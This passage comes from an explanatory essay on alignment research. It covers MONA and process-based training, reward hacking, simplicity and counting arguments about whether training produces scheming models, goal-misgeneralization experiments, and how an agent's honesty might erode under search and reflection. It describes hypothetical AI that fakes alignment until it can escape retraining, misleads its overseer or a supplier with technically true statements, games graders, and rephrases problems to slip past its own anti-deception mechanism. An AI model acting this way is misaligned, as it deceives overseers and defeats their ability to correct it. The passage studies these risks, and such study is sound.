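| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, short run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The 99.9% figure is what an almost perfect overseer can achieve, because DeepMind calculated the ideal approval from a policy already known to behave as intended. Heath's agent had only 1,536 steps of training, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of the new results come from single runs. An agent that rarely completes the task also has few chances to cheat, so its zero cheating rate is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

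DeepMind's own tests with imperfect approval were more encouraging. With noise added to the approval, the researchers still found planning horizons at which the agent did well without cheating, although cheating returned when the horizon was long enough. Training with MONA also corrected an agent that had started out always blocking the camera, so the method can change conduct as well as preserve it, at least when the overseer's approval clearly favours the intended behaviour.

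### How results get back in

MONA's protection depends on the overseer not using the actual results of the agent's actions. In a further test with the loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the resulting reward as approval. The agent quickly learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model picked up the hints. No reward flowed back through the agent's own later steps, but the approval itself was based on the result.

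Several methods called process supervision derive step rewards from results because human grading is expensive. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model to estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, then labels a step as a mistake when that estimate falls. A theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) helps explain what such rewards select for. The theorem concerns a step's advantage, meaning how much better the expected result is after the step than before, assuming that a fixed reference policy makes the later choices.

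Suppose the reference policy would solve a problem 40% of the time. A good first step raises this to 60%, and a second step solves the problem. The two steps earn 0.2 and 0.4, a total of 0.6. If the second step had ruined the solution, the steps would have earned 0.2 and −0.6, a total of −0.4. Either way, the total is the final result (1 or 0) minus 0.4. Since the 0.4 is the same for every policy, the policy that maximizes these step rewards also maximizes the final result. Training on them therefore selects for the same thing as outcome-based training, even though the agent gets a grade at every step.

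Results can also influence an overseer's approval more gradually. An overseer who has watched many projects will remember which kinds of step came before success, and may begin to approve them without knowing why they worked. If some worked because of a hidden trick, the overseer will be rewarding the trick. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version in which the overseer consults a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward, and so cause the overseer to approve the summary.

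But an overseer who never learns from results will keep making the same mistakes. For agents that use computers, a reply in the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post recommends showing the overseer the immediate effect of each action, such as the page a click opens. This would prevent many simple errors and seems fairly safe, because the overseer still doesn't see how the whole task turned out. The method gets closer to ordinary reinforcement learning as the overseer sees more of the task before giving approval.

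### Finding out what nobody knows

Byrnes thinks that process-based training would make highly capable AI much less useful, perhaps unable to do anything significant. For example, an AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. The question might be excellent, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design closely can't tell. If the training has worked as intended, the AI cares only about how its next proposal will look to the overseer, not about building a good aeroplane.

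On this view, the overseer has to be able to pick the useful proposal out of a thousand or a million similar ones, not just confirm that it is sensible, because nothing else in the training pushes the AI towards it. To do that, the overseer would have to repeat much of the project. Byrnes expects the problem to be especially bad for steps meant to learn something, because the reasons for investigating one thing and not another are often hard to explain.

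One reply is that the AI can explain its proposal before the overseer judges it. The overseer can also spend far longer on a judgement during training than would be practical in use, and judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is an expert policy's own expected future reward, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. This result is less reassuring for research that no expert knows how to do.

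An overseer's mistakes do more damage when nobody can correct them. Suppose a project needs 50 good steps and the overseer favours the right proposal 95% of the time. If one bad step ruins the project, it succeeds about 8% of the time. If a bad step only wastes a turn, the project takes about 53 steps instead of 50. Booking a restaurant is like the second case, since an agent that clicks on the menu by mistake can go back. Research is often like that too, but a team that rejects the crucial experiment may never learn that it was crucial.

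Byrnes's argument also assumes that an AI cares about a project only to the extent that its overseer does. Unlike the future systems he has in mind, today's language models have already learned from human text how people carry a project through, so an overseer might only need to discourage their worst steps. This makes process-based training look more practical. But if a model does well because it already aims for the project to succeed, it still has an outcome goal after the training.

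Both sides accept that training on process would reduce performance somewhat. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly. A MONA agent can still find strategies that nobody has thought of, as long as it can explain them. The loss is therefore limited to good ideas that people can't recognize before seeing them work, and nobody knows how many of these there are in science.

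### Whether step rewards make learning easier

Process-based training has advantages unrelated to safety. If a ten-step proof goes wrong at the seventh step, a grade for the final answer discourages all ten steps, including the six good ones. A grade for each step identifies the mistake and also catches solutions in which two errors cancel out. In a 2023 experiment by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, people marked each step of a model's mathematical solutions, and the researchers used the marks to train a separate model that checks solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over checking only final answers at about 8%.

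Step rewards are also useful when results arrive too late to train on. Ought's examples are government policy and forecasting the long-term effects of vaccines. Developers can easily train a system to predict what will happen in 30 minutes, but they can't wait 30 years to grade a forecast. An overseer can judge the reasoning behind a forecast straight away.

When results are available, the advantage of step rewards may be smaller than it seems. Jia and colleagues consider a fixed set of *n* recorded attempts, each with *H* steps and only a total score. They estimate the reward for each step from those totals and use the estimates to predict how well a new policy would do. Apart from a constant factor, the error in that prediction is at most

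√(*H*³ × *C* × ln(*N*/δ) / *n*),

where *N* is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the chance that the bound fails. *C* measures how well the recorded attempts cover what the new policy does. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the recorded policy did. Learning from step rewards depends on *C* as well, so learning from totals is harder only by a factor that grows as a power of *H*. Under this bound, doubling the number of steps could mean collecting eight times as many attempts.

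This result is much better than researchers had expected, because earlier analyses compared whole sequences of actions. Suppose the recorded policy chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always chooses the first. The new policy is twice as likely to take that action at any one step, but about a million times as likely to produce the whole sequence. If earlier choices don't affect later states, *C* is only 2. But for a language model that writes one word at a time, the state includes everything written so far, so *C* rises to about a million. The theorem still treats the two kinds of feedback alike, but its bound is then too loose to guarantee much for either.

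The comparison can also change when an agent has to explore for itself. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an efficient method for learning from final results in many such problems. But they also construct a two-step problem with *d* unknown quantities, where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with *d* if the agent sees only final results, and roughly as *d*² if it gets a reward for each step.

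In both papers, the step rewards are parts of the final score. So the theorems are about how quickly an agent can learn to achieve a result, and they don't cover an overseer who disapproves of a lie that would have helped achieve it. They also weaken the argument that developers will adopt process-based training simply because it is easier to learn from.

### What developers have chosen

Commercial pressure has mostly favoured training on results. Ought acknowledged in 2022 that developers can almost always improve a system's score on any single measure by training all of its parts together for that measure. The parts may then no longer make sense on their own. Developers of image recognition and language processing systems had already moved to this kind of training. Companies have some commercial reasons to keep parts separate, although each part can still be trained on results. A company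 that makes robotic arms, for example, might find it cheaper to combine a general vision system with a general control system than to train one network for the whole job.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, describes trying step rewards. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also found that a model trained to grade steps is vulnerable to reward hacking and takes extra resources to retrain. They relied on checking final answers instead. This is good evidence that grading steps is difficult in practice, but DeepSeek wasn't testing whether stopping rewards from flowing back would make a model safer.

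One reader of Farquhar and colleagues' post asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. The team replied that AI companies don't find every good idea, and that there wasn't yet much serious reward hacking for MONA to prevent. The paper advises against using MONA on current systems and recommends better monitoring first. That was in early 2025. The cheating rates Gray Swan reported in December 2026 make the scarcity of reward hacking a less convincing reason not to use MONA, though MONA would help only with cheating that takes more than one step.

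Some developers now reward results but check how the agent obtained them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a coding agent's work had to pass tests in a separate environment, where the agent couldn't interfere with the grading. Another model then examined the work that passed and gave zero reward to any that appeared to be a hack.

This makes cheating less rewarding, but a hack that is caught scores zero, which is no worse than an honest failure. Suppose an agent can solve a hard task honestly 10% of the time, while a hack always passes the tests. The judge would then have to catch more than 90% of hacks for honest attempts to score higher on average.

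### Valuing approval instead of conduct

An agent that reliably takes steps its overseer approves of may want the approval rather than care about the conduct itself. The overseer's verdict is part of the state of the world just after the step, so wanting it is an outcome goal, though one that looks only one step ahead. Such a goal gives the agent little reason to gather resources for the future, but it does give it a reason to mislead the overseer. Byrnes expects the agent's explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and then false wherever the overseer can't check them. He still considers this much less dangerous than manipulating people into helping the AI escape.

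An agent might also come to want the project to succeed. Overseers approve of steps they expect to have good consequences, so an agent that predicts consequences will be better at predicting approval. Byrnes therefore thinks a capable agent will probably develop some preferences about what happens after its next step. Training would weaken such a preference if it led the agent to give up approval now for a benefit later, but will strengthen it as long as the steps that help the project are also the ones that look best to overseers. Carlsmith's example of a company that rewards actions its staff expect to be profitable works the same way.

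Suppose an agent discovers that its overseer's favourite method gives wrong answers, and knows that the overseer would mark down any criticism of it. An agent that wants approval will keep using the method. One that wants the project to succeed might switch to another if it thought the overseer wouldn't notice. An agent that cares about being honest with its overseer will report the problem and accept the lower mark. All three could have identical records up to that point.

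Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a related risk. An agent might think about its own goals and choose a single step that commits its future self to pursuing them. MONA gives the agent no incentive to do this, but doesn't rule it out, because the agent's goals may differ from what training rewarded.

Written standards of conduct give developers another way to influence what a model learns. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organizes the company's guidance for its models around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. Anthropic calls its similar document a constitution, after a training method in which a model compares possible responses against written principles and its judgements become part of the reward.

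Developers can use standards like these alongside rewards for correct answers and completed tasks. If a model learns to follow a standard only through a grader's rewards, it may care only about the grade, which is the same weakness that training on an overseer's approval has. OpenAI is also exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter. A model that understood and shared those reasons could apply them to cases that no grader had covered, though understanding them would also help a model that only wanted a good grade.

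## Whether outcome goals are the simplest description of competent behaviour

Agents that want approval, success or honesty can all earn the same rewards, so something other than reward must determine which of them training produces. Researchers use the term *inductive bias* for a training method's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Many think neural networks are biased towards simple solutions. Some AI safety researchers infer that training will tend to produce unrestricted outcome goals, because a goal is simpler without limits on when, where or how the agent may pursue it.

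### Measuring simplicity in bits

A common measure of simplicity is *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given output. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short description, "repeat 01 half a million times". The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. A simplicity prior gives a program of *L* bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ before anyone looks at the data, so each extra bit halves the weight.

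A bias toward simplicity would help explain why networks do well on examples they have never seen. If the training points lie roughly on a line, a network will usually learn the line rather than an elaborate curve through the same points. Carlsmith cites work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that networks with random settings are more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones, even before training.

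### From simple programs to unrestricted goals

The simplicity argument assumes that training finds simple programs that score well. On varied tasks, a planner with a goal is much shorter than a list of responses to every situation. Limiting the goal's time or scope, or how the planner may pursue it, makes the program longer. Training should therefore favour planners whose goals have no such limits.

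Several people have defended parts of the claim that outcome goals are the simplest description of competent behaviour. According to *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, Ngo has suggested that goals are much simpler to specify as desirable outcomes than as constraints, such as obedience. Carlsmith suggests that a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem might still care whether the problem gets solved after the time is up, since making it indifferent could take extra work.

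Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) develops the argument furthest. He divides a model into a picture of the world, a planning procedure and an objective. Any model that does well on hard tasks will need much the same picture and procedure, so models differ in description length mainly because of their objectives. He then compares three kinds of model, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he has the same values as God, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to stay out of hell.

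A model like Christ needs a full description of what its developers want, and one like Luther needs a reliable way to find out. A model like Pascal can have any simple long-term goal, provided it realizes that behaving well in training will help it pursue that goal later. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment, and Carlsmith calls it *scheming*. The first two objectives take longer to describe as the developers' wishes become more complicated, but the schemer's does not.

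### A worked example

Suppose the clinic's insulin agent could have any of four designs, with these invented lengths.

| Design | Length in bits | Prior weight, compared with the planner that wants only vials |
|---|---|---|
| A table of responses | 20,000 | 2⁻¹⁴⁸⁰⁰ |
| A planner (5,000) with the goal of getting vials (200) | 5,200 | 1 |
| The same planner and goal, with a rule against lying (300) | 5,500 | 2⁻³⁰⁰ |
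| The same planner with a pointer to "do the task given, in the accepted way" (250) | 5,250 | 2⁻⁵⁰ |

All three planners are at least 14,500 bits shorter than the table, so simplicity strongly favours planning, but this doesn't show what goals the planner will have.

The rule against lying takes 300 bits to describe, so the odds against it start at 2³⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10⁹⁰ to 1. Training data can still overcome these odds. Suppose some training orders reward only honest requests. On these orders, the agent with the rule always asks honestly, and the agent without it does so half the time. Each order halves the relative weight of the agent without the rule, so the odds are even after 300 orders and favour the rule by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 after 400. If the agent without the rule would ask honestly only once in a thousand times, 31 orders are enough to favour the rule. But orders on which both agents would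 ask honestly anyway don't change the odds, even if there are a million of them.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which preferences the training data can distinguish. This also applies to time limits on goals, since training weakens the long-range goal of Carlsmith's coin collector only when that goal reduces its reward. Developers can give a model more choices between immediate reward and later results, though this works best before the model understands that it is in training.

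Hubinger's schemer is a harder case because it asks honestly on every training order. It behaves the same as the agent with the pointer on all of them, so only their lengths affect the odds. If the schemer wants only vials and needs no other machinery, it is 50 bits shorter, and the odds favour it by about a quadrillion to one. If it needs 60 extra bits to reason about training and watch for a chance to stop pretending, it is 10 bits longer, and the odds favour the agent with the pointer by about a thousand to one.

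Hubinger expects this extra complexity to be small, because the schemer can work out how to behave while running instead of storing the answer. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning might well need parameters of its own. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real model, and Hubinger doesn't know how large the gap is. He thinks developers could fairly easily overcome a 10-bit advantage for scheming, but might have to redesign training to overcome one of 10,000 bits.

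### What counts as simple for a network

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A programming language with a built-in command for "lie" could state the rule against lying in far fewer than 300 bits. But any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, so the choice of language adds at most a constant. Carlsmith isn't sure that such constants are small enough to ignore here. In the example, a 1,000-bit translator could reverse the order of the three planners but couldn't make the table shorter than any of them. The case for planning is therefore much more secure than the case for any particular goal.

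Experiments also suggest that simplicity depends on the network and its task. Hubinger says that a network learning to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another always relies on colour. But when Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents to find coloured shapes in mazes for *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, most relied more on shape.

A network that has learned from human text already has many concepts of conduct. Carlsmith estimates the size of one by supposing that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. Even a schemer would need these concepts to understand what its trainers want. The relevant complexity is therefore what the model must add to make a concept it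 already has guide its behaviour.

If a model's concepts were in a numbered list, a goal could be specified by pointing to a number. Pointing to item 15 takes 4 bits, pointing to item 125,355 takes 17, and 20 bits are enough to pick out any of a million concepts. A rule against lying might then take about 20 bits instead of 300, and 20 of the informative training orders would cancel the disadvantage. Carlsmith warns that real networks may not store concepts in anything like a list, but the example shows how much the argument depends on what a model has already learned.

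Hubinger replies that it is hard to point at the right thing. A duckling that follows the first creature it sees has a simple way to find its mother, but it will follow a person if it sees one first. A model might likewise learn to obey a certain person, or whoever types on a certain computer. Correcting each mistake would take more training and perhaps a longer pointer. This is a good reason to doubt that a model will learn exactly the standards its developers intended. But a model with slightly wrong standards of conduct could still be very different from one that cares only about outcomes.

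Carlsmith also estimates that a shorter pointer would save few parameters. Even if a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits would be enough to point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, choosing the simplest possible goal over an average one would save at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. In the worked example, however, the same 50 bits gave odds of a quadrillion to one.

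The two results differ because they assume different reasons why simplicity matters. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simple goal frees parameters for other uses. If that is the only benefit, using 50 fewer parameters hardly matters. But if training behaves like a draw from the simplicity prior, a difference of 50 bits matters enormously. Mingard's work supports something like the second view, but it concerns the whole function a network computes, not a goal inside it.

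If training favoured simple goals strongly enough, and the path it took didn't matter, then training a model to collect gold coins might produce a schemer that wanted to maximize hydrogen, assuming that was the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and most accounts of scheming involve a goal with some connection to training, such as getting gold for all time.

### Counting goals

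Another argument for expecting schemers is that almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well until training ends, whereas only a few goals would make it value good behaviour for its own sake. If training is equally likely to produce each of these goals, it will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), answer that similar reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. They describe a network that learned addition from 992 problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, and almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, yet the network learned to solve new ones. Networks can fit their training data and fail on everything else. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately made some that scored no better than chance on new examples, while a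 network with ordinary training scored 98.5%.

In the discussion of the essay, Byrnes defends Hubinger's reply that one should count programs rather than functions. Suppose all programs are 30 bits long. A function that takes 10 bits to specify leaves 20 bits free, so about a million programs compute it. A function that takes 25 bits leaves only 5 free, so only 32 programs compute it. Counting programs therefore favours simple functions and correctly predicts that networks learn to add. Byrnes concludes that the counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent. This reply preserves the counting argument but gives up the assumption that all goals are equally likely, so one still has to know how long a description each goal needs.

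Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument with a network that memorizes its training examples and gives the same answer to every other problem, which might seem simpler than learning to add. The parody doesn't refute the argument, because the network would have to store 992 answers of about 14 bits each, or roughly 14,000 bits, and a program that adds is far shorter. Their complaint that "simple" is ambiguous still stands.

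*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. "A random chord" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose it, and neither does "a random goal".

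One commenter replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share under almost any reasonable way of choosing. The post's author answered that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce an animal with legs, yet evolution has produced legs reliably. The author accepts that counting can reasonably make us less confident that a model's goals are good, but how much less depends on how strongly training selects for good ones.

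Belrose and Pope also question whether a network would have a planner and a goal as separate parts, because a planner that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information irrelevant to its current one. Even an explicit objective inside a system might not describe what the system does. They imagine hospital software in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the software might tell staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. It wouldn't hack its own server to change the scores, because nothing in the classifier's training would make such a plan score best.

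This example is evidence against the idea that every internal score becomes a far-reaching aim. It is less convincing for the systems Hubinger worries about, which can predict and compare the real effects of their plans. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less, whereas Hubinger expects it by default. Refuting the counting argument can't justify a figure that low, because the lack of a good argument for scheming is not evidence against it.

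They do offer some evidence against it, including that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically at a subtle sign that it could escape. But a useful assistant must also react sharply to small changes, such as adding the word "not" to an instruction.

### Assistants without a hidden goal

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* compares a schemer with a model that follows instructions helpfully, harmlessly and honestly. Both have to work out what each task requires and what counts as good behaviour. The schemer also needs a standing goal, and probably some way to tell when a takeover might succeed. The essay therefore questions whether there is any reason to consider the schemer simpler.

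In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton similarly expects that after models have learned from large amounts of other data, developers will keep training them to follow directions within ethical limits that aren't only about consequences. If a model understands these standards before it has any long-range goal, learning to follow them may be an easier change than acquiring such a goal and then inferring from it that it should follow them.

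Many goals are also limited by nature. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives the examples of baking bread, winning a particular chess match and scheduling appointments that don't clash. A network need not represent the chess goal as "win matches" with a restriction to this match, even though we can describe it that way. In an example from Carlsmith that needs no time limit, a model might care whether its answer is honest and be indifferent to the consequences. The premise that limits are extra clauses therefore seems false for some of the most important conduct preferences.

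A limit that a model learns in training might not match the one its developers intended. For example, a model could learn to finish a task within 100 clicks without learning anything about hours or days. If it later had to wait a day between clicks, it might work towards the same result for more than three months. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes goals that reach beyond the episode somewhat more likely.

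Byrnes replies differently to the point about extra machinery. He agrees that most networks can't deceive people or plan far ahead, and that this makes scheming less likely in a network chosen at random. But he argues that anyone asking about a very powerful AI has already assumed it has these abilities, so the need for them no longer makes scheming less likely. That is fair for abilities, but an instruction-following model could have the same ones and still not need the schemer's goal.

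Speed might also count against scheming. A schemer has to reason from its own goal to what its trainers want, and Hubinger accepts that this makes it slower than a model that wants to behave well. He doubts that this slowness will do much to prevent scheming, because developers build larger models so that they can do more computation. In one translation experiment, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data. Hubinger takes this as evidence that favouring speed makes models generalize badly, although a network's size is only a rough measure of how much reasoning it does.

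Developers could instead reward a model for using less computation on average. Hubinger thinks this might prevent deception on easy tasks, where the extra thinking would be wasteful. On tasks that require a lot of reasoning anyway, deception might still be the easiest way to score well.

Scheming would also have to arise through a series of small adjustments. Hubinger suggests that training could turn a desire for gold coins in one episode into a desire for gold coins forever. The model would then have a reason to do whatever training rewards, so its score would rise. But Carlsmith points out that training responds only to improvements from tiny changes. A model whose goals extend slightly further into the future gains no reason to scheme if it still can't escape retraining within that time. He doubts that a tiny change to the brain could turn someone who mostly wants to be with his family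 into someone devoted to the distant future. He doesn't rule it out, since people once used a similar argument to claim that eyes couldn't evolve.

### What goals trained agents have learned

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin is a well-known early example. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix the problem. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned to seek the coin. This supports the idea that a few informative examples can be enough to teach an agent the intended goal when that goal is fairly simple. It provides little evidence about scheming, because such a small agent was far from capable of it.

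Brown and Young studied how goals form over a longer course of training. Their agents learned to find an object with a particular colour and shape in mazes eight squares wide. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one object, while others trained on a first object and then a second. Each stage lasted three million steps. The main comparison used 108 agents, 96 of which had two stages. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. The pairs included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals in training.

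The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score, much like a chess rating, and tested the scores on pairs of objects they had not used to set them. For about 90% of these pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often.

The agents' training history also affected their preferences. Features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage, even if the second object didn't have them. A feature that both objects had became more valuable, and the second object's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

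Brown and Young built a mathematical model that reproduces these effects. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values until the object reaches a target. If all features are equally easy to learn and the agent trains for long enough, each stage changes the list of feature values from *w* to

*w* + ((*T* − φ·*w*)/|φ|²) φ.

Here *T* is the target, φ has a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest, φ·*w* is the object's current value, and |φ|² is the number of features it has. If the target is 4, the formula gives these values.

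| Training | Red | Black | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black ring only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red ring, then black ring | 2 | 1 | 3 |

When the second stage begins, the black ring is already worth 2 because of its shape. Training has to add only 2 more, which it splits between "black" and "ring". "Red" keeps its value because no red object appears in the second stage. By the end, a red ring is worth 5 and a black ring only 4, so the agent would prefer the object from the first stage.

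The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. It has only 57 adjustable settings for 298 agents, including some that trained with distracting objects in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still made good predictions about agents with two. What an agent had trained on mattered much more than the order, since a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, while one that used only the last stage did worse.

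These results count against the idea that training simply replaces old goals with the shortest description of what it currently rewards. But the study used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one run for each agent. Every agent also earned its reward by reaching an object, so the results can't show whether networks find outcome goals easier to learn than conduct preferences. If language models resemble these agents, the standards of conduct they learn from human text and any bad goals they learn early could both survive later training that doesn't penalize them.

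## How conduct preferences could erode in an agent that plans and reflects

An agent that leaves training with good standards of conduct may not keep them. It will continue to search for better plans, and it may think about its own preferences and help build the systems that replace it. According to the reflection argument, these activities favour outcome goals over conduct preferences. Byrnes calls this the "Internal Competition Argument" in *Foom & Doom 2* and considers it "probably wrong, or at least overstated", though he is a little unsure.

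Suppose the clinic's insulin agent wants vials and dislikes lying. It might find ways to mislead the supplier without saying anything false. It might remove its dislike of lying. Or it might build a *successor* (a later version of itself or another agent that it puts in charge) without that dislike.

### Keeping to the letter of a rule

In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Gillen and Barnett distinguish shallow constraints from deep ones. A shallow constraint is easy to state or build in, but it stops serving its purpose when an agent searches hard for ways to get what it wants. Their example is a ban on explicitly false statements, which an agent can get round by choosing which facts to reveal or by using technically correct but misleading definitions. The essay *Deep Honesty* observes that most people also avoid literal falsehoods but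 often choose which true things to say for their effect, perhaps to get their friends to see a particular film.

The clinic's agent loses 100 points for lying, so it prefers the honest request, which scores 450. Now suppose it thinks of another message: "Our refrigerator is empty, and forty of our patients cannot live without insulin." Both statements are true, but all forty patients have a month's supply at home. If the message brings 495 vials, the agent will send it.

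More search makes this kind of failure more likely. Suppose a rule wrongly permits one plan in 10,000, and those plans bring the most vials. An agent that compares ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. An agent that compares 100,000 plans will almost certainly find one and choose it. Gillen and Barnett therefore treat writing a constraint as a problem of adversarial robustness, in which the rule has to withstand a search for its weak points. They think writing such a rule is difficult but not impossible.

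A deeper constraint might penalize the agent if talking to it made the supplier's beliefs less true. With a 100-point penalty, the misleading message scores 395 and the honest request again scores higher. Gillen and Barnett make the same point about murder. A ban on actions that look like killing wouldn't slow down a determined murderer, so the law defines murder by its outcome and the killer's intent and causal influence.

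Gillen and Barnett add that deep constraints are most naturally represented as outcomes. But a conduct preference can require as much foresight as an outcome goal. To follow the constraint against deceiving the supplier, the agent has to predict what the supplier will believe. The constraint still isn't an outcome goal, because the agent would lose no points if the supplier got the same false belief from a newspaper.

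Byrnes's more general reply is that "optimization pressure" comes from the AI itself, which will pursue what it wants by methods it wants to use. People sometimes talk about this pressure as if it were an outside force that wears down the AI's scruples. The sincere friend in his example puts effort into being a good friend, not into finding remarks that are hurtful but technically allowed. Byrnes imagines an AI that puts the same effort into honesty, looking for subtle ways its plans might mislead people so that it can avoid them, and for clearer ways to explain itself to its supervisor.

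Gillen answered in the forum discussion that even a sincere agent will look for ways to achieve everything it wants without breaking its rule, and that it will see these as clever solutions, not loopholes. If he is right, the danger depends on what the agent's preference covers. An agent that minds misleading people can search for clever solutions safely, because the ones it accepts won't mislead anyone, but an agent that minds only false statements will willingly send the message about the refrigerator. In that second case, search has exposed a difference between the agent's preference and the one its developers meant to instil, without eroding the preference the agent has.

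### Removing the preference

Some apparent scruples come from false beliefs rather than preferences. *Without fundamental advances* describes an AI that learns to solve puzzles and could cheat by hacking the program that checks its answers. Penalties for hacking might make the AI dislike hacking, or they might instead teach it, falsely, that hacking doesn't work. An AI with the false belief would behave the same way until it learned that hacking works, and then its apparent scruple would vanish.

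*Deep Deceptiveness*, a 2023 essay by Nate Soares, describes an AI trained against deception until it has a mechanism that detects the beginnings of deceptive thoughts and shuts them down. The AI notices that it can't think certain problems through and treats this as a fault. It restates one of these problems in abstract terms that the mechanism doesn't recognize, and solves it. The solution deceives the AI's operators, although no single step looked deceptive. Soares calls the details fanciful but expects something like this to happen, because restating problems is part of general intelligence and developers can't train it out of an AI without making it far less capable.

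Soares sees two ways to avoid this problem. Developers could make sure that the AI never combines its thoughts this way, which would require a deep understanding of its mind. Or they could build an AI whose goals deception wouldn't serve, so that it could think as hard as it liked about deceiving people and still decide against it. A mixed agent can be like this. In the clinic example, the agent chooses honesty however it restates the problem, provided that the restatement keeps the 100-point penalty. That condition is hard to meet, because the AI in Soares's story goes wrong when its aversion doesn't carry over to the restated problem.

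One participant in the discussion of the essay doubted that training would produce anything better than such an aversion. They thought punishing deception might leave an AI with a set of flinches, which it would later treat as obstacles to its real goals. Byrnes replied that a desire to be honest and a desire to invent something can each get in the way of the other, so the conflict alone doesn't determine which one the AI would give up. He accepted that punishment could be a poor way to teach honesty, because an AI that finds it unpleasant to think about deception may avoid checking whether its plans are deceptive.

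An agent might also deliberately remove a real preference about its own conduct. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to murder people. Gandhi refuses because he wants people to stay alive and expects that more of them would die if he took it. Outcome goals usually give an agent this kind of reason to keep them. But if Gandhi cared only about whether his present act was a murder, he would have no objection to the pill, since taking it isn't murder, and he would take it for a small payment.

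Byrnes agrees that an agent with two competing desires might get rid of one, but denies that it must. His example is an agent whose utility is *A* × *B*. Suppose it has ten hours to divide between producing *A* and producing *B*, at one unit an hour. Five hours on each gives a utility of 25. If it stopped caring about *B* and spent all ten hours on *A*, the result would be worth 10 × 0 = 0 under its present utility function, so it keeps both desires. This shows that competing desires can last, but *A* and *B* are both things the agent will produce in the future, so each desire gives it a reason to go on caring. The example doesn't show that a preference about the present act alone would last.

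Reflection could also be a side effect of good planning. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent's plan as a stack, with its broadest aims at the top and its immediate steps at the bottom. The insulin agent's stack might run from being a helpful and honest assistant, to getting insulin, to asking the usual supplier, to sending an email. If nobody answers the email, the agent should step back and try something else. The paper proposes that an agent should step back whenever rebuilding the plan from some level, using everything it now knows, would change what it does next. An agent that steps back earlier wastes time working out the same plan again, and one that waits longer wastes time on a plan it will abandon.

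This rule applies to every level of the stack, including the top. If the agent would give up an aim after examining it, and giving it up would change the agent's next step, the rule requires the agent to examine that aim. An agent could therefore behave well for a long time because it never questioned its honesty, then stop behaving well when it became a better planner. Both conditions have to hold, so examination does no harm if the agent's honesty would survive it.

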